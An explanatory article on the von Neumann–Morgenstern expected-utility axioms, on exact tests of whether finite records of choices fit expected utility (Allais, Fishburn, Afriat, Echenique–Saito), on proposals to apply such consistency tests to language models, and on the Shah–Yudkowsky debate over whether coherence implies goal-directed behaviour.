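# Testing whether an agent's choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

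## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms demand of an agent's choices

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a proof in the 1947 edition. The theorem connects an agent's preferences under risk to a number, called utility, for each possible outcome. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. It can be described as picking whatever offers the highest utility on average exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, the vNM axioms.

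According to the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists adopted the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem because it let them translate claims about unobservable utilities into claims about preferences, and so about tendencies to choose. Experimenters have since tested the axioms on people, animals and, more recently, language models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a questionnaire on the four axioms and reported the share of each model's decisions that complied. But the axioms concern preferences over every possible option, and a questionnaire collects a limited number of answers. How much those answers can show about an axiom depends on exactly what that axiom requires.

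### Lotteries, preference and indifference

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities sum to 1. A train journey with a 90% chance of arriving on time is a lottery, and so is a sure thing, whose single outcome has probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Suppose an agent likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. One lottery it might face is a ticket with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam.

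The notation pX + (1−p)Y is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. If X or Y is itself a lottery, the agent multiplies the probabilities through and treats the result as a one-stage lottery. Many authors build this step into the set-up, but Stefánsson lists it as a separate axiom. In his example, an agent should value £5,000 for three heads in a row exactly as much as £5,000 for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight, though someone who enjoys the suspense of repeated tosses would value the two differently.

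The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means the agent finds X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between X and Y, written X ∼ Y.

### The four axioms

Completeness requires that for any lotteries X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. This is easy to accept for a choice between Cardiff and Bangkok, but the agent must also be able to compare a 30% chance of Amsterdam with Bangkok otherwise to a 60% chance of Amsterdam with Cardiff otherwise. The agent may be indifferent between two lotteries, but it violates completeness if it has no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational agent must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The game theorist Robert Aumann, in a 1962 passage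 that Stefánsson quotes, thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, since it covers hypothetical lotteries the individual will never face. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring at least a weaker condition, that an agent with gaps in its preferences could fill them without violating any of the other requirements.

Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. An agent that ranks Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam must rank Cardiff over Amsterdam. The usual defence is the money pump argument. If the agent instead preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff, a trader could swap its Amsterdam option for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and then charge a small fee to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. The agent would end up with its original option and slightly less money. Not everyone accepts the axiom. If a buyer compares cars A and B on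 speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, the philosopher Larry Temkin and others see no reason why the three verdicts should be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, and transitivity then holds.

Continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which pX + (1−p)Z ∼ Y. For the holidaymaker, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, say with a 75% chance of Cardiff, is exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. The axiom rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people feel that way about risking death to win $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

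Independence requires that for any X, Y and Z, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. If the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, it must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Both tosses give Amsterdam on tails, so the agent's preference should depend only on what it gets on heads.

Fishburn and Wakker (1995) point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern never explicitly stated this last axiom, even in their third edition, and that the omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Stefánsson give only the "if X ≽ Y, then" half, which is too weak. For example, an agent could be indifferent among all lotteries with any chance of a car and prefer each of them to no chance at all. It would satisfy the half-axiom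 and the other three axioms, yet no assignment of utilities would fit it, because a 10% chance and a 90% chance of the car would need the same expected utility.

### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An agent's preferences over all these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u for which X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). An agent with such preferences is vNM-coherent.

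The converse, that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. Preferences are complete and transitive because any two numbers can be ordered and that order is transitive. Independence holds because mixing Z into both lotteries multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each, which leaves their order unchanged. Continuity holds because, as p runs from 0 to 1, the expected utility of a mix of X and Z passes through every value between theirs, including Y's.

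The other half works by construction. The worst outcome, Amsterdam, gets a utility of 0, and the best, Cardiff, gets a utility of 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and some lottery that gives Cardiff with a certain chance and Amsterdam otherwise. That chance, here 0.75, becomes Bangkok's utility. Suppose the agent then faces a lottery it has never considered, with a 50% chance of Bangkok and a 50% chance of Cardiff. By independence, replacing Bangkok with its equivalent lottery makes the new lottery no better or worse for the agent. The result is an 87.5% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome with the worst otherwise, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance.

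The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam had been assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4. In general, if u fits an agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Utility is therefore like temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and the size of a degree. On either holiday scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. These scales can't be used to compare one agent with another. Two agents might both put Bangkok at 0.75 even if one would love Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad of the three.

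An agent can satisfy the axioms without maximising money, contrary to a common misreading. It may turn down an even bet to win or lose £5,000, for example, provided that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Maximising expected money is the special case in which utility increases linearly with money. In a January 2026 paper, Tak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with its reasoning mode on. The model switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff overtook the sure sum. This is evidence about the shape of the model's utility function, which the axioms do not specify.

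### How many lotteries there are

The phrase "all lotteries" matters because the theorem applies when an analyst has observed choices between all pairs of lotteries, as Lim and Strzalecki (2026) explain in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*. Suppose an experimenter approximates this with the three holidays, using only probabilities in steps of 0.1. That gives 66 lotteries, which make 2,145 pairs to ask about and 45,760 triples in which a cycle could appear. Five outcomes on the same grid give 1,001 lotteries and 500,500 pairs. A person answering one question every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about 58 days to get through those pairs.

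Even that would not complete the test, because the theorem requires a set of lotteries that contains every mixture of its members. An even mix of a 10% chance and a 20% chance is a 15% chance, which is not on the grid. Without the grid there are infinitely many lotteries, so an experimenter can only test a sample of them.

### Preference and choice

The axioms are about preferences, but an experimenter records choices. Some economists define preferring X to Y as being disposed to choose X over Y. This view, known as revealed preference, still has defenders, at least for empirical economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better or more desirable, a state of the agent that explains its choices and is distinct from them. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Peter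 Fishburn (1970) left preference undefined and explicitly assumed that preferences govern decisions "to a greater or lesser extent" and that a decision maker would generally rather carry out the alternative it prefers.

Testing the axioms requires at least three assumptions about how an agent's choices relate to its preferences. First, the agent understands the options as described. If a question gives a 75% chance of Cardiff, the agent must act as though the chance is 75%, and must not add anything to the outcomes that the description leaves out, such as the disappointment of losing after turning down a sure thing. Second, its preferences stay fixed throughout the test. An agent that learns something about Bangkok halfway through can give cyclic answers even if its preferences were never cyclic. Third, each choice reflects a preference and not a slip, a misreading or a habit of picking the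 first option. When answers conflict, either the axioms or one of these assumptions has failed, and the experimenter can't tell which from the answers alone.

### What a finite record could refute

If we assume for now that an agent's choices reveal its preferences, transitivity is the easiest axiom to refute. Three choices are enough: Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. They refute it only if each choice counts as a strict preference. If choosing Cardiff showed only that Cardiff was at least as good, an agent indifferent among all three holidays could have made the same choices. An agent indifferent among all lotteries could have made any set of choices, which is why Lim and Strzalecki treat choices as strict preferences.

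Two choices can be enough to violate independence, as when an agent picks Cardiff over Bangkok but then picks a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam over one between Cardiff and Amsterdam. A set of choices can also conflict with the axioms without containing a pair of this kind, as with the choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953.

No finite record of choices can refute continuity. Suppose an agent refuses to risk death for $10 when the chance of death is one in a thousand, then one in a million, then one in a billion. The axiom requires only that some suitable probability exist, and there is always a smaller one that nobody has tried. Lim and Strzalecki show that, for a finite set of strict choices, a strengthened form of independence is enough by itself to decide whether some expected-utility maximiser could have made them, so continuity adds nothing. It is therefore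 hard to interpret a questionnaire item on continuity, such as those in the battery Tak and colleagues used, which covers all four axioms. Such an item must either assume how small a chance should be small enough, or ask the agent directly whether a suitable probability exists, which records what the agent says rather than what it chooses.

Whether a test can detect violations of completeness depends on the answers it allows. In a forced choice, the agent must pick one of two options and cannot answer "neither" or "equal". If its pick is taken to be its preference, completeness holds automatically, so a perfect score carries no information about the agent. The economist Itzhak Gilboa calls completeness, on this reading, "almost a matter of definition". If the experimenter does allow "neither", that answer might express either indifference or a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference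 that survives a small improvement to one of the options.

An ordinary forced-choice questionnaire can therefore reveal violations of only two of the axioms, transitivity and independence. If it reveals none, the answers may be EU-consistent, meaning that at least one expected-utility maximiser could have given them. EU-consistency is a property of the answers, so it is distinct from vNM-coherence, which is a property of the agent.

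The difference matters because anyone who knew a vNM-coherent agent's utilities could compute its choices in situations it had never met, so long as the outcomes were among those already measured. If the holidaymaker is vNM-coherent, then with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok determines its preference or indifference in all 2,145 pairs on the grid and in every pair off it. For example, it would choose a lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Cardiff over one with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam, because the expected utilities are 0.875 and 0.8, even if nobody had ever asked it about that pair. With five outcomes, the utilities of the three between the best and the worst would determine its preferences in all 500,500 pairs on the corresponding grid. If an agent is not vNM-coherent, its choices can't be computed this way even after a run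 of consistent answers, and its next answer could go either way.

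## The view that a finite set of choices can be tested exactly

Economists who study revealed preference test whether an agent's recorded choices are EU-consistent, but they do not claim that this shows the agent is vNM-coherent. For any finite record of choices between lotteries, a computer can determine exactly whether the record is EU-consistent. Checking the axioms one at a time is not enough, because an axiom applies only if the record contains the comparisons it mentions. Lim and Strzalecki show that a record can satisfy all four vNM axioms even though no expected-utility maximiser could have produced it.

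### The Allais choices

The standard example is the pair of questions that Allais published in 1953. The first offers either $1 million for certain (1A) or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (1B). The second offers either an 11% chance of $1 million (2A) or a 10% chance of $5 million (2B), with nothing otherwise. Many people choose 1A and then 2B. They don't want to risk getting nothing when a million is certain, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for the larger prize.

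| | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 1A − 1B | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| 2A | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2A − 2B | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

The two rows of differences are identical. In either question, taking A instead of B moves ten percentage points from $5 million, and one from nothing, to $1 million. The gain in expected utility is therefore the same both times:

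EU(1A) − EU(1B) = EU(2A) − EU(2B) = −0.01u($0) + 0.11u($1m) − 0.10u($5m)

This number must be positive if the agent strictly prefers 1A and negative if it strictly prefers 2B. On a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, preferring 1A implies that the utility of $1 million is above 10/11, while preferring 2B implies that it is below 10/11.

Yet the two choices violate none of the axioms directly. The agent answered both questions, so the record gives no evidence against completeness, and no finite record can refute continuity. Testing transitivity requires a chain of choices linked by shared lotteries, and no lottery appears in both questions. Independence applies only when one pair of lotteries is made by mixing the same third lottery into both members of another pair. Mixing always shrinks the difference between the two lotteries' probabilities. In Allais's two pairs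 the differences are the same size, so neither pair can be made from the other this way, and the record satisfies independence vacuously.

Both pairs can be built from a third pair that the agent was never offered, $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Mixing an 11% chance of each of these options with an 89% chance of $1 million produces the first pair, and mixing it with an 89% chance of nothing produces the second. If the agent were now offered the third pair and took the million, independence would require 2A, but it chose 2B. If it took the gamble, independence would require 1B, but it chose 1A. Either answer would therefore reveal a violation that a check of the original record could not detect.

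A program could also derive the axioms' consequences for lotteries outside the record, but Lim and Strzalecki point out that there is a continuum of such deductions to try. The same gap affects questionnaires that report a separate score for each axiom, as Tak and colleagues did for language models. Such a score counts only conflicts within the questionnaire's chosen groups of questions. The same answers may contain other conflicts across questions that nobody thought to compare.

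### Each choice as a limit on the utilities

The exact test starts from utilities instead of the axioms. Let u be a list of utilities, one for each outcome. For each choice, let v list each outcome's probability in the chosen lottery minus its probability in the rejected one, as in the difference rows above. The choice fits u if u·v > 0, where u·v is the sum of each utility times the matching entry of v. The lists u that fit a given choice form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

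A record is EU-consistent if and only if all its half-spaces share a point, and any such point is a utility function that fits the whole record. The usual Allais answers are not EU-consistent because they give a vector and its negative, whose half-spaces lie on opposite sides of the same boundary and have no point in common.

Conflicts can also involve three or more choices, no two of which conflict. Suppose the holidaymaker chooses Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam. It then faces these two lotteries:

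- X: 40% Cardiff, 40% Bangkok, 20% Amsterdam
- Y: 20% Cardiff, 30% Bangkok, 50% Amsterdam

X minus Y equals 0.2 times (Cardiff minus Bangkok) plus 0.3 times (Bangkok minus Amsterdam). The first two choices imply that both terms have positive utility for the agent, so it must choose X to satisfy the axioms. If it chooses Y, every pair of the three choices fits some utility function, but no utility function fits all three. Checking the record against each axiom separately would again miss the violation, because the record contains no cycle and no diluted pair.

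Fishburn had already given an equivalent test in 1975, in *Separation theorems and expected utilities*. The test uses the convex hull of the vectors v for all the choices in the record, which is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The record is EU-consistent if and only if the hull does not contain the zero vector.

If the hull contains zero, the experimenter can pick one of the questions at random, with the weights as probabilities, so that the agent's chosen options and its rejected options amount to the same lottery overall. For the Allais choices, a fair coin is enough. Tossing it to select between the chosen options, 1A and 2B, gives a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 5% chance of $5 million. Tossing it to select between the rejected options, 1B and 2A, gives exactly the same chances, even though the agent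 strictly prefers its chosen option whichever way the coin lands.

If the hull contains zero, no utility function fits the choices. Some weighted average of the vectors is then zero, so the same weighted average of the numbers u·v is also zero, which is impossible if they are all positive. If the hull does not contain zero, the point of the hull closest to zero has a positive dot product with every v, so its entries work as utilities.

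The utilities found this way can be absurd. An agent that chooses 1A and 2A produces the vector (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10) twice, so that vector is the closest point. Its entries, used as utilities, put $5 million below nothing. The vNM axioms allow such preferences. An experimenter can add the assumption that more money is better by treating the agent as if it had also chosen $5 million over $1 million and $1 million over nothing. The choices of 1A and 2A pass this stricter test too, for example with utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.95 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million.

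### Strong independence and the cost of checking it

Lim and Strzalecki also restate the test as a condition that resembles an axiom, called strong independence. It applies to two pairs of lotteries whose differences point in the same direction, so that p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some positive λ. An agent that chooses p₁ over q₁ must then choose p₂ over q₂. Ordinary independence covers only pairs linked by a genuine third lottery. Strong independence also covers pairs whose differences are equal (λ = 1), such as Allais's, and pairs that could be linked only by a "lottery" with a negative probability.

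The version for k choices replaces the single multiple with a sum. If the agent chose p₁ over q₁, p₂ over q₂ and so on up to pair k − 1, and if

pₖ − qₖ = λ₁(p₁ − q₁) + … + λₖ₋₁(pₖ₋₁ − qₖ₋₁)

with no λ negative, then it must choose pₖ over qₖ. The holiday example breaks this condition for k = 3. So does an ordinary cycle, because Cardiff minus Amsterdam is Cardiff minus Bangkok plus Bangkok minus Amsterdam. Transitivity therefore needs no separate check.

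A record of n choices is EU-consistent if and only if it satisfies the n-choice version. When there are fewer outcomes than choices, it is enough to check groups of as many choices as there are outcomes. With three outcomes, for instance, any inconsistent record contains a group of three or fewer choices that is itself inconsistent.

Strong independence is easy to compare with the classical axiom, but it is a poor basis for a computer program. The condition must hold for every numbering of the n choices and for either order of the two lotteries in each pair, which makes 2ⁿ·n! arrangements. That is about 3.7 billion for ten choices and more than two trillion trillion for twenty.

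Searching for the utilities directly takes far less computation. The computer looks for utilities between −1 and 1 that make the margin s as large as possible, subject to u·v ≥ s for every choice. The record is EU-consistent exactly when the largest possible margin is above zero. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Fishburn's condition gives a second linear program, which searches for weights instead of utilities. Together, the two programs return either a utility function that fits the record or a weighted set of choices that proves none does.

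Lim and Strzalecki show that expected utility theory is easier to test on finite data than its axioms are, although economists often justify axioms on the ground that nobody could try out infinitely many utility functions. Their finding is a strong reason to test the theory directly, though the result of such a test applies only to the recorded choices. One careless answer can turn a pass into a failure, and some sets of questions, such as lotteries with randomly drawn prizes, would let almost any answers pass.

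### Choices as strict preferences

The test works only if each choice is treated as a strict preference. If the requirement were only u·v ≥ 0, assigning the same utility to every outcome would fit any record of choices.

Assuming that more money is better rules out equal utilities, but the Allais choices can still satisfy the axioms. If the utility of $1 million is exactly 10/11, the agent is indifferent in both questions and could choose 1A and 2B by breaking the two ties differently. This is a poor explanation of what people do, because a large share of them would need to have exactly that utility and break the ties in the same pattern. Indifference is more plausible for a single agent that has to answer many questions it does not care about. Lim and Strzalecki adopt the strict reading because most experiments force a choice. They expect most of their results to hold in experiments that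 let the agent report indifference and record those answers separately.

### Purchases from a budget

Some experiments let the agent divide a budget among several goods instead of choosing between two options. Each purchase gives much more information, because the agent has passed over every other bundle it could afford. The economist Sydney Afriat found the exact test for such data in 1967. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, developed it into a method that assumes no particular formula for utility or demand.

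Suppose a shopper buys 2 loaves of bread and 4 bottles of milk when bread costs $1 a loaf and milk $2 a bottle. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 loaves and 2 bottles. Each purchase costs $10, but each week the shopper could have bought the other bundle for $8.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out this pattern and longer versions of it. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases leads from the first to the second. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never bought y when x was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem states that a record satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some utility function that ranks another bundle higher near every bundle. This condition excludes an agent that is indifferent to everything, as strictness does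 for lotteries.

The theorem also supplies inequalities that a computer can solve. Each purchase t gets a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar at that moment, such that for every other purchase s

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − cost of bundle t at those prices)

For the shopper, one inequality requires the second bundle's utility to be at least 2λ₁ below the first's, and the other requires the first's to be at least 2λ₂ below the second's, so no numbers satisfy both. The survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) points out that whenever some utility function of this broad kind fits a set of purchases, a concave one fits too, so data from ordinary budgets can never show that a consumer's utility function is not concave.

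GARP tests whether choices are consistent with maximising some utility function over bundles, which is a weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent can buy claims that pay $1 if a fair coin lands heads, at $1 each, and claims that pay $1 if it lands tails, at $2 each. It buys more tails claims than heads claims. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but swapping the two quantities would have given the agent the same lottery for less money, so no expected-utility maximiser who likes money would buy this bundle.

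When the probabilities are known, as here, *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2014) gives an exact condition for risk-averse agents. The test divides each claim's price by the probability that it pays, giving an adjusted price. Within one purchase, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser must hold less of a claim with a higher adjusted price. To compare purchases, the test multiplies ratios of adjusted prices around closed loops of purchases, so that the unknown value of a dollar in each purchase cancels out. The record passes if every such product is below one.

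### Bets without given probabilities

In most real decisions, the agent is not given the probabilities. Subjective expected utility, which Leonard Savage axiomatised in 1954, describes an agent that has its own probabilities and utilities. Savage's axioms, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, concern preferences over every possible option. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a test of subjective expected utility for a finite list of purchases.

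Their starting point is the condition for an optimal purchase. If the agent gives state s the probability μₛ and holds claims worth xₛ in that state at price pₛ, then

μₛ × u′(xₛ) = λ × pₛ

where u′ is the utility of one more dollar and λ is again the value of a dollar in that purchase. An observer sees only the prices and the holdings. But if the agent is risk-averse, u′ never rises as holdings grow, so a larger holding needs a higher price to be offset by something else. Echenique and Saito combine holdings from different purchases so that the unknown probabilities and the λs cancel, which leaves a condition on prices alone.

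The condition, called the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU), applies to any list of pairs of holdings in which the larger holding of each pair is on the left, and every state and every purchase appears on the left as often as on the right. For each pair, the price of the left-hand holding is divided by the price of the right-hand one. The product of these ratios must not exceed one. A record of choices satisfies SARSEU if and only if some set of probabilities and some concave, increasing utility function fit it. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a linear program can check the condition efficiently.

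One of the paper's examples has only two purchases and two states, rain and dry. When rain claims cost $1 and dry claims cost $2, the agent buys two of each. When both cost $1, it buys eight rain claims and no dry ones. This record satisfies GARP, because the second bundle would have cost $8 at the first prices and the agent spent only $6. But the first purchase makes sense for a risk-averse agent with a smooth utility function only if it thinks dry weather is twice as likely as rain. Yet at equal prices, it puts all its money on rain. The formal test pairs the eight rain claims with the earlier two, and the earlier two dry claims with the later zero. The product of the price ratios is 1/1 × 2/1 = 2, so the record fails.

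The failure shows that expected utility and risk aversion can't both hold, but either could be the false one. Someone who thought rain and dry equally likely could have made both purchases while maximizing expected utility if their utility rose steeply just before $2, slowly from there to $6 and steeply again after that. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, dropped the assumption of risk aversion. A budget contains infinitely many bundles, but they proved that the chosen bundles only need to be compared with affordable ones made up of zeros and amounts the agent chose somewhere in the record, which leaves a finite set of inequalities to check.

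They applied the method to an experiment in which each subject made 50 purchases with known probabilities. Almost no subject's choices fitted any utility function exactly. With some tolerance for error (a CCEI of at least 0.9), more than 80% of subjects satisfied GARP, and more than half of those also fitted expected utility. In experiments that did not give subjects the probabilities, Echenique, Imai and Saito found in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) that most subjects' choices fitted some utility function but not subjective expected utility. These results show that expected utility is not too flexible to fail, because the tests can distinguish people who consistently pursue some goal from those who also pursue it in the way expected utility requires.

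A record of choices that fails one test can then be tested against a weaker theory. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives checkable conditions for agents that hold several utility functions at once and choose cautiously among them. But according to Echenique, nobody had yet found an exact test for the general idea that an agent's bets are guided by some set of probabilities, whether or not the agent maximises expected utility.

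### Testing language models without an answer key

The economist Isaiah Andrews has proposed using these theorems to evaluate language models. Most benchmarks compare a model's output with correct answers or human ratings. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a consistency test needs neither, because it compares the model's answers with one another. The tester generates choice problems, gives them to the model and computes how far the answers are from fitting any single objective. The number of comparisons needed makes such experiments impractical with people, but it is less of an obstacle with models because computers can easily generate many problems.

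Andrews sets out three tests. The first uses Afriat's theorem and covers budgets, and the second uses Echenique and Saito's theorem and covers bets. The third uses a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to check stated probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone can sell it a bet that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't for 50 cents, making a sure profit of 10 cents. De Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is open to such a sure loss if and only if no probability distribution fits it. Fishburn's condition has the same form and could serve as a fourth test, for choices between lotteries with stated chances.

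Andrews's main argument for these tests is that, because each condition is both necessary and sufficient, no other test of the same answers could show a passing model to be irrational. For a fixed standard of rationality, the argument is decisive. If the record passes, at least one agent that meets the standard could have given all those answers, so any test that rejected them would also reject that agent. A benchmark that checks only some of the axioms offers no such guarantee, as the Allais choices show. Passing guarantees nothing about answers the model has yet to give, and many different utility functions usually fit a record that passes.

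Andrews also suggests using the tests in training. A pass or fail result gives a training process little information, so he pairs each test with a score that measures the size of the violation, such as the sure profit in de Finetti's case. Reducing the score to zero would make the model's answers consistent without specifying what it should believe or want. He stresses that the resulting beliefs and goals "could be terrible", and treats the scores as a supplement to other methods.

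Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because there is no clear reason to expect its answers as a grocery shopper to match its answers as a pension investor. He also recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting any inconsistency between the answers as a violation. This makes the test harder to pass and guards against passing a model whose choices are consistent only under one wording.

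Few such tests exist. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave budget problems to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model's choices came very close to satisfying GARP, but the problems involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no test of Echenique and Saito's condition, or any similar condition, on a language model's choices.

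## The view that any behaviour fits some utility function

An exact test needs a list of outcomes, which the experimenter chooses. The usual answers to Allais's questions violate the axioms if the listed outcomes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million, but the same answers could satisfy them with a longer list. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers conclude that passing a test means little unless the outcomes are fixed first, because any behaviour can satisfy the axioms if the list is long enough.

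### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the most general version of this argument in 2018. A robot whose motors follow a random number generator might jerk left or right at each step, producing one of 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. If the outcomes are whole histories, a utility function can assign 1 to the history the robot produced and 0 to the other 1,023. The robot maximised this function, since no other behaviour could have scored higher.

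The construction also works for an agent that responds to what it sees in a world where chance affects events. The agent's policy is a rule that gives its next action after every possible course of events. A complete history gets utility 1 if every action in it follows the policy, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, however the chance events turn out.

The Allais choices also fit some utility function if the outcomes are complete sets of answers. The agent then made only one choice, among four possible patterns of answers, so there is no other choice for it to conflict with.

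Shah concluded that an agent can fit a utility function without having goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, restates the argument as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The reply calls this "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between vNM-coherence and goals.

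The argument is correct, and it implies that a pass is informative only relative to a list of outcomes. When the outcomes are fixed in advance, a record of choices can still fail the test, and in the budget experiments almost no subject passed exactly. Shah's utility function is useless for prediction, because an analyst has to know the whole policy before writing the function down.

### What counts as waste

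Shah was responding to an argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of utilities will give up something it wants and get nothing in return. In one example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples for nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two.

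Another example concerns a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Moving the money would save more lives. To avoid every mistake of this kind, he must act as though a life had a consistent price in dollars, even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and never thinks of a number. (The rule is only approximate when some options are too large for what is left of the budget.)

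Yudkowsky concludes from this that an AI so capable that humans could not catch it wasting resources would, by default, look to them like an expected-utility maximiser. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes a different step, arguing that an agent can avoid such losses without having complete preferences.

Alice's trades are a waste only if she cares about the fruit she ends up with and not about how she got it. If she enjoys haggling, or wanted apples from a particular neighbour's tree, she may have lost nothing she valued. Similarly, someone who flies to Paris and then home has paid for two flights to end up where they started, but they haven't wasted the money if they wanted the holiday. Yudkowsky acknowledges assumptions of this kind. He notes in a footnote to the pizza version of the money pump that it assumes the agent prefers more money to less, and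 he allows in the essay that someone may "prefer some particular apples to other particular apples". His argument starts from what the agent wants and derives consistency in how it trades those things off. Shah's robot "wants" its own exact sequence of twitches, so nothing it does counts as a waste by that standard.

The two therefore differ on whether there are grounds to expect an agent to care about results. Shah accepts that there may be, but says they must come from outside the axioms. For example, people build machines to get things done, and a training process that scores a system on what it achieves will penalise running in circles, and so tend to remove preferences for circular histories. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues against Shah that the coherence arguments themselves push agents towards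 having goals. The point about training seems right for systems trained on results, but it relies on evidence about how someone made the agent, which a record of choices between lotteries does not contain.

### Splitting one outcome into two

Philosophers had discussed a milder version of the problem for decades, one that doesn't require treating whole histories as outcomes. The Allais chooser's preferences fit a utility function if we split "nothing" into two outcomes, plain nothing and nothing after passing up a sure fortune.

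Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million 0.9 and winning $5 million 1. In the second question, the gamble on $5 million has an expected utility of 0.1 and the gamble on $1 million has 0.099, so the agent should choose the gamble on $5 million, as most people do. In the first question, the risky option has an expected utility of 0.901 and the sure million has 0.9, so the agent should gamble, but most people take the sure million. If regret gives winning nothing a utility of −0.2 when the agent has turned down a certain million, the risky option's expected utility falls to 0.899, and the usual pair of answers maximises expected utility.

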